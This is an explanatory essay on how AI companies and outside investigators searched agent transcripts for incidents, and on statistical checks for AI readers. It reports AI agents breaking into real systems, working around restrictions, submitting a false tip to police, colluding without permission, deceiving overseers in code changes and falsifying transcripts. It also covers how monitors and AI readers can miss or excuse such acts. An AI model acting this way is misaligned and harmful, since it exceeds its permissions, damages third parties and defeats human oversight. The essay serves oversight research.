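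The cull also corrected a weakness in the July search, which had relied on Anthropic's beliefs about which tests could reach the internet. Those beliefs were in doubt because the incidents had happened in tests that Anthropic thought were sealed. The cull looked for addresses in the text, so it did not depend on knowing how a test had been set up. It could still miss a case if the transcript did not record the address.

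One person reading 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would need about 380 working years. Five minutes would also be too short for the transcripts that mattered most. The runs in the four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and in one of them the model took 1,881 actions, which would leave the reader about a sixth of a second per action.

Software can read 481 million transcripts, but the cost explains why Anthropic culled them first. If Claude's reading cost ten cents a transcript, 9.2 million would cost $920,000 and 481 million would cost about $48 million. People would also have to check whatever Claude flagged. With a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, they would have to read 920 harmless transcripts from the 9.2 million, some of them very long.

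People can mistakenly dismiss true cases at that point. Anthropic found this in a related process, where automated monitors flag flawed training tasks and people decide whether to remove them. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The contract lawyers in the Redgrave test made a similar mistake.

Anthropic knew about the four incidents before the wider search, which found them again and no other case "of similar or worse severity". The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, gives the mistaken impression that the wider search discovered them.

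### What four out of four can prove

Finding known incidents again is a recall test, and a small one. Suppose the four were a random sample of all the incidents in the 481 million transcripts. If the search had a recall of 47 percent, its chance of finding all four would be 0.47⁴, or about 5 percent. With 95 percent confidence, then, four out of four shows only that recall was at least about 47 percent:

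Lowest recall = 0.05^(1/*n*), where *n* is the number of known incidents, all of them found

To show a recall of at least 90 percent, the search would have to be tested on 29 known incidents and find every one. Anthropic had only four real incidents, too few for this test.

The four break-ins were also not a random sample. An AI search had found three of them, so those three may have been easier than average for an AI reader to recognise. All four came from the same kind of test and the same outside company. Anthropic also knew what they looked like before it designed the wider search, so its staff would naturally write instructions that suited them. The true recall for less familiar incidents could therefore be below 47 percent.

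The result is more reassuring about incidents that closely resemble the known ones. If the transcripts had contained five more such incidents, a search with 47 percent recall would have had a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Anthropic therefore probably missed few similar break-ins in the transcripts it searched, unless they share a feature that hid them all from the search.

A random sample of the 472 million transcripts the cull rejected would have revealed little about incidents this rare, but it could have shown whether the first stage missed many transcripts with evidence of internet access.

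The search also found only what its criteria covered. An agent can damage Anthropic's own systems without reaching the internet, so the first stage might have rejected its transcript. The agent that deleted other users' jobs on an internal computing cluster left no monitoring record. Anthropic searched "many" of its tests outside cybersecurity, which implies that it left some out.

The search also did not cover records held by other organisations. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. This incident is not among the four Anthropic found, so even the number of publicly known cases was higher than the search total.

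### Believing what the model wrote

In July, Anthropic reported that in the transcripts it had found, Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence for Claude's belief was mainly the chain of thought, in which the models often called their surroundings simulated. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to behave as intended.

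Anthropic withdrew that interpretation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward conclusions that let them continue the task.

One experiment used the transcript of Claude Mythos 5, the model whose behaviour worried Anthropic most. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the pieces of evidence from the transcript, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1 percent of its actions.

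The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the researchers asked the copies a direct question that nobody had asked the original model. The original model didn't address that question at 27 percent of its actions. But it described the evidence as part of a simulation at another 72 percent, so the missing question can't explain most of the difference.

A second experiment weakened one of the July report's more hopeful findings. An unreleased research model had recognised that its target was a real company and stopped. Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism because the model was the newest of the three. When researchers replayed the transcript from that point, allowing up to ten more actions each time, the model stopped in only 5.5 percent of the replays. The July report had described the model's behaviour correctly, but a single transcript could not show how often the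 model would stop.

The replays may understate the model's caution. If the decisions to continue are partly independent of each other, the model might well have stopped at a later step. Anthropic does not know whether they are.

Researchers could not read all the output of these experiments, so they used language models to classify much of it. They designed the classifiers and read the flagged answers, but could not check every label by hand. Anthropic is therefore more confident in comparisons between experimental conditions than in any single percentage. Webber's evidence on search tests supports this preference, which is a reason to trust the large difference between 79 and 1 percent more than either number.

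The first version of the September assessment also wrongly stated that the research model had entered several neighbouring systems. Anthropic corrected this the next day to say that the model had tried to access several but had entered only one.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. It found that one kind of monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning would have led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The second stage of the wider search found that case, but its reader was also a Claude model, and a persuasive explanation in another transcript could have misled it.

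Since July, Anthropic has added a classifier that monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. This result is encouraging, but Anthropic built the monitors after the incidents, so it has the same limitation as the recall test on the four known cases.

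### The false tip to the police

The September search found no other case as severe as the four, but this did not rule out milder ones. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several. In some, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In others, it had run commands on a server, reached restricted data or got around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies.

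Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal effects and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. It briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names it is hard for outsiders to check Anthropic's judgment of how serious the cases were.

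The Philadelphia police discussed one case publicly. On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Officers then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. The police department responded that unsolved cases involve grieving families and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that the department complained that Anthropic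 had not informed it for months.

The tip was sent five days before the July search, but that search covered cybersecurity tests, and the tip was sent during a different kind of task. A reader looking for break-ins might also pass over the transcript, because anyone may fill in a public form. The action was wrong because the information was false. To find it, someone would have had to think of searching for false statements to outsiders.

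The police had a copy of the tip all along, but it went unnoticed in their spam until they knew to look for it. It then confirmed Anthropic's account, and an auditor would value it as outside evidence. By luck, the spam filter also prevented any harm to the investigation, which Anthropic's own safeguards had not done.

Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The company is also changing its training to reduce what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task.

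### Letting others read the transcripts

The Next Web points out that legal duties to report AI incidents begin only when a company knows about them, and that Anthropic's search shows how expensive it is to find out. This gives companies a reason not to search, because one that searches thoroughly will have more to disclose than one that never does, and may look worse. Anthropic therefore deserves some credit for searching its old transcripts and then publishing what the first search had missed.

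Still, Anthropic itself chose the population, wrote the criteria, supplied the reader and judged the severity. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis of that incident. In July it said it could not yet release more, to protect the organisations affected.

Under the agreement announced in September, METR was to have much wider access. It could examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who had permission to share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended. At five minutes a transcript, one investigator working full time could read about 3,800 in eight weeks, so METR would also need software to select which ones to read.

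## Outside investigators at OpenAI: reading AI transcripts with AI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing cooperated without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published in August, describes an outside investigation by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

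The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run, and a copy of a message board where the agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, they contained about a billion words in total, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them.

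### The terms of access

OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days at the end of July, then for two more visits in August. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

The agreement covered seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test encouraged their behaviour. OpenAI had requested the last question. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

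OpenAI also chose the period the transcripts covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of them came from the final week. According to OpenAI, related misbehaviour began in May and continued after 13 July.

The investigators could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95 percent of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers could not use it either. METR had just published a proposal for such investigations, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The proposal called for outsiders to run every model involved, check whether the behaviour recurred in similar situations, and search the training data for earlier cases. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

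OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. OpenAI limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, though their private report to OpenAI had included more than 100. They also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

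OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims.

### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

OpenAI selected the transcripts, so the investigators needed to know how much the selection left out. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each message's author. If the transcripts were complete, the search should find every author.

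On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Fifteen of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI agent identified who wrote only three of them. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and identified six. It also repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

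OpenAI then searched for the name of the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. This time the AI agent found the exact action behind each of 93 messages out of 100, and probably identified the author of six others. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. "Well over" is slightly too strong, because one failure in 100 shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the share was at least about 95 percent. Wijk and colleagues also estimated that the transcripts recorded only a little over 90 percent of the activity, because some had gaps or ended early.

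This test is probably the strongest part of the investigation because it compared two separate records. Anthropic's July search, which missed a whole batch of transcripts, had no such check. But the test would miss an agent that never used the board, since that agent would appear neither in the messages nor in the transcripts OpenAI had selected by the board's name.

### How the software read the record

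The investigators relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also offers to the public. They used it in three stages:

1. The investigators chose a behaviour to look for, such as attempts to deceive people. Sol went through every transcript in sections, listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
2. An analysis agent, also running on Sol, read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others. It went back to some of the transcripts for context, sometimes with the help of further agents, and wrote up its conclusions and the best examples.
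3. The investigators read the write-ups and checked what they could against the original text.

They ran twelve of these sweeps over the full set. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting them process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit. At that speed, one pass over 1.3 billion tokens would take just over three minutes.

The total of $400,000 comes to about $300 a transcript. At that price, reading the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's wider search passed to Claude would cost $2.8 billion. Shorter transcripts would cost less, but such close reading is realistic only for a small number of serious incidents.

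The investigators sorted the board's messages separately. Simple text-matching rules divided them into types, such as questions and results. An analysis agent then drew up 56 subject categories, and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned messages to them. The investigators did not have time to check how much of the surrounding text Terra had received for each message.

The investigators read many messages themselves, along with selected passages from many transcripts. Analysis agents had picked most of the passages, OpenAI's researchers had pointed out some, and others were random. The agents also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to absorb in the time available. For three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of the analysis.

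### Where the machine readers failed

The analysis agents did well at estimating when each action took place, a task with a clear right answer. The transcripts did not record these times, so the agents estimated them from clock readings elsewhere in the text. In a test on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, though the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions, and the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes.

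Tasks that required judgment went less well. The software confused two kinds of cheating so often that the investigators merged the categories. A search for test agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were genuine. The analysis agents also built a database of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts, far more than the board contained. The database probably included messages that the test agents had tried and failed to post. The report's charts of message topics rely on this database.

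Some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it made a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Misleading summaries are harder to catch than missing data. In one case, a test agent described a malicious code change in harmless-sounding terms, and the analysis agent's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, because other test agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often accepted a test agent's view of events uncritically. They warn that their examples may therefore make the test agents look more honest, and the agents' teamwork more impressive, than they were.

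The test agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, and an early sweep for deception missed this. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, but they might have missed more skillful ones, as can happen with a company's forged invoices.

The investigators spot-checked the software's work where they could. As in a document review, checking what the software selected could not show how much it had missed. Reading a random sample large enough to catch rare behaviour would probably have taken more than six days.

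Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They add that, without AI, they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had.

### A reader that had taken part

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation. It accounted for about 5 percent of the activity and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the last set. The main model came from the same company.

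The copies of Sol that read the transcripts had no memory of the incident and no obvious reason to protect the copies that took part, but they probably had the same habits of judgment. If Sol tends to treat approval from other agents as permission, it may do so both when it acts and when it reads about similar actions. This could explain the second opinion on the code change, though one case is not enough to tell a shared bias from ordinary poor judgment. Either way, asking another copy of Sol was a weak check.

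The investigators saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed one. They also worried that reading about agents that cooperated against the rules might make Sol more likely to do the same.

Some readers of the report asked whether the investigators could have used another company's model. OpenAI might reasonably have refused to send an unreleased model's reasoning to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Using one would have reduced the risk of collusion, although models from different developers can still make the same mistakes.

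The investigators also needed OpenAI's help to use Sol. Its safety filters at first interfered with the analysis because the transcripts were full of hacking, so OpenAI gave the investigators access without those filters.

### How independent the investigation was

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, showed them the agents' unedited reasoning, and invited them back twice to address gaps they had found. By contrast, the plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* could not find out how many people were checking the AI's decisions.

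Critics argued online that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation chooses the questions and dates, provides the software and can redact the result. Investigators who want access to the next incident also have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. One critic wanted AI companies to give investigators the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted a law requiring it if the companies refused.

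The critics are right that OpenAI controlled what the investigators could examine. Within those limits, the investigators seem to have acted independently. Their test showed that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete. OpenAI then supplied a better one, and the published report describes both.

Another objection was that the method would fail when it mattered most, because if AI systems really were conspiring against people, the AI reading the evidence might be one of the conspirators. The authors largely concede this. The objection matters less for findings that people can check directly, such as the existence of a particular message, than for the finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, which depends on Sol not having missed or excused such attempts. OpenAI's researchers also had the impression that such attempts were rare, and their own monitoring, though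 unfinished, had found nothing notable by then.

### METR's later reports on Anthropic

METR has since published three assessments of Anthropic, but none is the investigation of the four break-ins that Anthropic announced in September. METR had apparently not published those findings by early December.

The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October and was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments.

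The other two came out on 5 November and drew on much wider access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. Anthropic provided free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

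| | OpenAI incident | Anthropic's risk report, misalignment section | Anthropic's research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Transcripts, messages and interviews | One internal report | Internal data and interviews |
| Company's power over the text | Could redact | Could redact or veto | Could redact |
| What it removed | Some details, including most verbatim reasoning | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

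METR estimated, with high uncertainty, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

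In the companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of mid-July. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. METR published that doubt even though Anthropic had the power to redact, but outsiders cannot examine much of the evidence METR saw.

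In November, a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

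## How a machine reader can be checked

The investigators at OpenAI spot-checked their software where they had time, but these checks could not show how much it had missed. A more systematic check can compare the software with people on a random sample, compare two readers with each other, or test whether the software finds planted records. Each method produces a number that depends on an assumption, and that assumption can fail.

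### Correcting the machine with a human sample

Suppose software reads a million AI transcripts and flags 3.0 percent of them because the AI system gave a user false information. Some of those flags are wrong, and the software has missed some real cases. People then read a random 2,000 of the transcripts. The software flagged 3.1 percent of that sample, but the people flag only 2.5 percent. The software therefore overcounts by about 0.6 percentage points, which the auditor subtracts from its figure for the whole collection:

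Corrected rate = machine's rate on all records − (machine's rate on the sample − people's rate on the sample)

Corrected rate = 3.0% − (3.1% − 2.5%) = 2.4%

Survey statisticians had long used this formula for averages. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regressions and other statistics, and named the correction the rectifier. The corrected rate is right on average even if the software is badly biased, provided that the sample is random, people label it correctly, and the software was not trained on those labels.

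People could estimate the rate from their 2,000 transcripts alone, but adding the software's flags usually narrows the margin of error. At 95 percent confidence it is

Margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the machine's errors ÷ *n* + variance of the machine's flags ÷ *N*)

where *n* is the size of the human sample and *N* is the size of the collection. An error counts as +1 if only the software flagged the transcript and −1 if only the people did. Say that both flagged 45 of the 2,000, the software alone flagged 17, and the people alone flagged 5. The margin is then 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.68 without the software. To match that on their own, people would have to read about 4,400 transcripts.

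Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. Running the software on ten million transcripts instead of one million would hardly reduce it, but having people read more transcripts or making the software more accurate would.

Poor software can make the estimate worse. If the software and the auditor had agreed on only 20 flags, the margin would be 0.83 points, wider than if the auditor had ignored the software. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by weighting the software's flags by how well they predict the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the original correction to language models that grade other models' answers. Auditors still have to plan for enough human reading, and *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns that researchers who treat machine labels as human labels will choose samples that are too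 small.

The method reveals almost nothing about very rare events. A margin of 0.46 percentage points is 4,600 transcripts in a million. If ten of the million record a serious break-in, the corrected rate will look the same whether the software found all ten or none, and the human sample has only a 2 percent chance of including any of them. Such events matter more as use grows. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people now use language models so much that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent afterwards.

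### Two readers and what both missed

With a second reader, reviewers can estimate how many items neither reader found. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Say one reader finds 80 incidents in a set of transcripts and another, working separately, finds 60, with 48 on both lists. The second reader found 48 of the first reader's 80, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all incidents, then its 60 finds imply a total of 100:

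Estimated total = first reader's finds × second reader's finds ÷ finds in common = 80 × 60 ÷ 48 = 100

Together the two found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 incidents, so about eight remain. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses a slightly adjusted formula to estimate how many infections went unrecorded. That formula would give a total of 99.8 incidents here. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) works out the mathematics for two authors looking for papers to include in a literature survey. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) uses a related estimate, based on a group of classifiers, to decide when a document review can stop. The method performed well in simulations on several collections.

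The formula assumes that the second reader is no more likely to miss an incident that the first reader missed than any other. But there might be another 100 incidents in which the agents used a code that neither reader understands. The lists would still contain 80 and 60 incidents with 48 in common, and the estimate would still be 100. The true total would be 200, and the readers would have found 46 percent of the incidents instead of 92 percent.

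No further analysis of the two lists can reveal this mistake. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains that models can fit the same lists equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals. It advises against publishing any estimate if nobody can justify the assumption behind it. Even reasonable choices can give quite different answers. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a literature search where one capture-recapture model estimated 82 missing articles and another estimated 127.

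Anthropic's searches for break-ins show how the formula can mislead. The July search found three incidents, and the wider search found those three and one more. The estimated total is 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which implies that none remain to be found. But Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it designed the second search, and it used its own models as readers.

### Whether language models miss the same things

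Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

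Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They also asked nine models to judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51 percent to 41. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish the cause of the correlation.

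More recent models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For six leading models, including three from Google, the average correlation was 0.44. Hossain and colleagues convert such figures into an equivalent number of independent judges:

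Effective number = judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × average correlation) = 6 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.44) = 1.9

Adding five weaker open-weight models raised the effective number to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. But a majority vote of all eleven models was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

A correlation of 0.56 would make a capture-recapture estimate greatly understate how many incidents both readers missed. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents and two readers each miss 100. If the readers were independent, they would miss about 10 of the same incidents. With a correlation of 0.56, they would miss about 60 of the same incidents, and both would find about 860. The formula would then estimate the total as 900 × 900 ÷ 860, or about 942. Since the two readers found 940 between them, an auditor would conclude that only two incidents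 remained, when there were actually about 60. Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation on a different task, so the figure for reading transcripts could be higher or lower.

Voting doesn't reliably help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the correct answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that several models shared.

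The evidence on favouritism is more mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how different judges treated the same model's answers, which separates favouritism from the quality of the answers. Models from four open-weight families gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. But those models are fairly old, and *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that used newer models as judges, found no strong pattern of favouritism.

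### Planting known items

A tester can also add records with a known answer to the collection and count how many the software finds:

Recall on planted items = planted items found ÷ planted items

If someone plants 50 invented break-ins among a million transcripts and the software flags 45, its recall on them is 90 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 78 to 97 percent. Planting invented cases makes up for the shortage of real ones. Anthropic had only four real incidents on which to test its search, but it could have added invented ones.

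The result of a test with planted items applies only to items like them, and real items may be harder to find. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to check code that describes computer chips. The code contained either a real mistake, which another AI model had made while writing it, or an artificial one, made by changing a single symbol. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real mistakes and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped symbol stands out, while the real mistakes are in code that a model wrote to look right.

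The gap can be much wider. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by feeding software huge numbers of altered inputs. The fuzzers found about 85 percent of the bugs planted in 16 test programs, but none of the 50 real, previously reported bugs in the same collection. The planted bugs tended to lie in code that ran often. Fuzzers don't read text, but a tester could easily make a similar mistake with transcripts by planting incidents that all use obvious words such as "password".

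Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted errors in academic papers and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. When Gemini checked papers one at a time or in small batches, it found 75 percent of the absurd errors, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain", but only half of those that reversed a claim's meaning. Given eight papers at once, it found 4 of 144 errors and reported others that did not exist, including a "telepathic squirrel". The researchers supplied links instead of text, so the model may have failed to open the papers, and the 75 percent figure is based on only 12 errors. A simple program could have caught the invented findings by checking whether each quoted phrase appeared in the paper.

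Scores also depend on the source and number of planted items. In *FLAWS* (2025), errors that GPT-5 inserted in papers were generally harder for models to find than those Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), one model found 91 percent of security flaws when each file contained one, but 39 percent when each contained nine.

A tester also has to count false alarms, because software that flags nearly everything can get a high recall score. In Mahmud's test, GPT-4.1 missed fewer than 2 percent of the faulty designs but rejected 59 percent of the correct ones.

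Testers can also use real items that somebody found another way, instead of invented ones. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) used 40 code changes that had introduced security flaws at one organisation. Its engineers, hired testers or outside bug hunters later discovered the flaws. Such a test is more realistic, but it leaves out any type of flaw that all those people tend to miss. *Four Ledgers, Not One Score* (2026) makes the general point that nobody can calculate a detector's recall without a thorough search for what it missed.

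An author who expects software to read a record can write it to mislead the software. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) found that testing only one form of manipulation understates this danger.

### Is a measured error rate enough?

People disagree about how much these checks can establish. Some think a measured error rate is enough, because institutions relied on human reviewers for decades and seldom measured their accuracy. The lawyers in the BART case believed they had found three quarters of the relevant documents, but they had found a fifth. By comparison, the best models in Mahmud's test classified about 97 percent of designs correctly.

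Measurement also shows whether the software is improving. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 errors that had led to corrections or retractions of mathematics and computer science papers. The best result in the original version of that test was 21 percent, though that version covered more fields and included many errors in images. A court or regulator that rejected such a tool for being imperfect might end up relying on a human reader who is worse.

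The main reply is that one model can repeat the same mistake across a whole collection. Suppose five emails record a price-fixing agreement, and each goes to a different lawyer who misses a third of relevant documents. If the lawyers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five emails are missed is 0.4 percent. A model that doesn't recognise the code word for the agreement could miss all five. Running the model again may not help. When Mahmud asked three models to judge each design five times, all five votes agreed on 93 to 94 percent of designs, and majority voting did not improve accuracy.

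People's mistakes do seem to vary more than models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But human reviewers on the same case follow the same instructions, so they can make the same mistakes too. The contract lawyers in the Redgrave test probably shared an idea of relevance that differed from the expert's. So the advantage of human reviewers is smaller than the example of the five emails implies.

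Error rates are a good basis for deciding whether software can replace a team of reviewers on an ordinary document request. But they are weak evidence that a collection contains no critical item, and equally weak whether software or people did the reading.

### Does the reader have to be independent?

Another view is that a reader should be independent of both what it reads and whoever pays for it. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models under investigation at OpenAI and also read the transcripts. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) describes how a model can judge an action differently when the action appears to be its own. A company that pays for the reader may also choose the records, set the questions and edit the report. Removing such a conflict of interest in advance is easier than proving later that it affected the result.

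A model from a different company may not provide an independent check, because it may make the same errors as the model it is checking. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that, contrary to its prediction, an auditor from Google's Gemma family did not share fewer errors with a Qwen judge than another Qwen model did. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that a different type of machine judge made many of the same errors as language models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families may overstate how varied a group of models is.

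An auditor can deal with this by measuring directly how independent the readers are. Hossain and colleagues recommend running the candidate readers on a small set of examples with trusted answers to see which mistakes they share. That set has to include the kind of item the auditor is worried about, so the difficulty with planted items applies here too.

Financial independence does not prevent mistakes. EY was a separate firm from Wirecard and still let Wirecard explain away the trustee's letter. But better software cannot replace financial independence. METR had to leave out most of its most informative evidence about Anthropic's research because Anthropic could redact the report, and no measure of shared errors would detect that omission.

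### Can any reader be enough?

The most sceptical view is that reading cannot provide enough assurance, because every reader depends on the same record. McKesson's auditors read forged invoices that agreed with each other. The agents at OpenAI falsified parts of about 7 percent of their transcripts, and one of Anthropic's agents left no monitoring record at all. A second reader would find the same false text and the same gaps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly argues that any number of models reviewing a program would still judge it against a specification they did not write and cannot question.

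*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) offers some practical evidence from a project that used AI agents to look for software defects. In three cases, all the AI reviewers agreed on a wrong finding. The reviewers could catch faulty reasoning, but the project also needed tests on real software to catch factual errors. Auditors do much the same when they write to a bank to confirm a company's balance.

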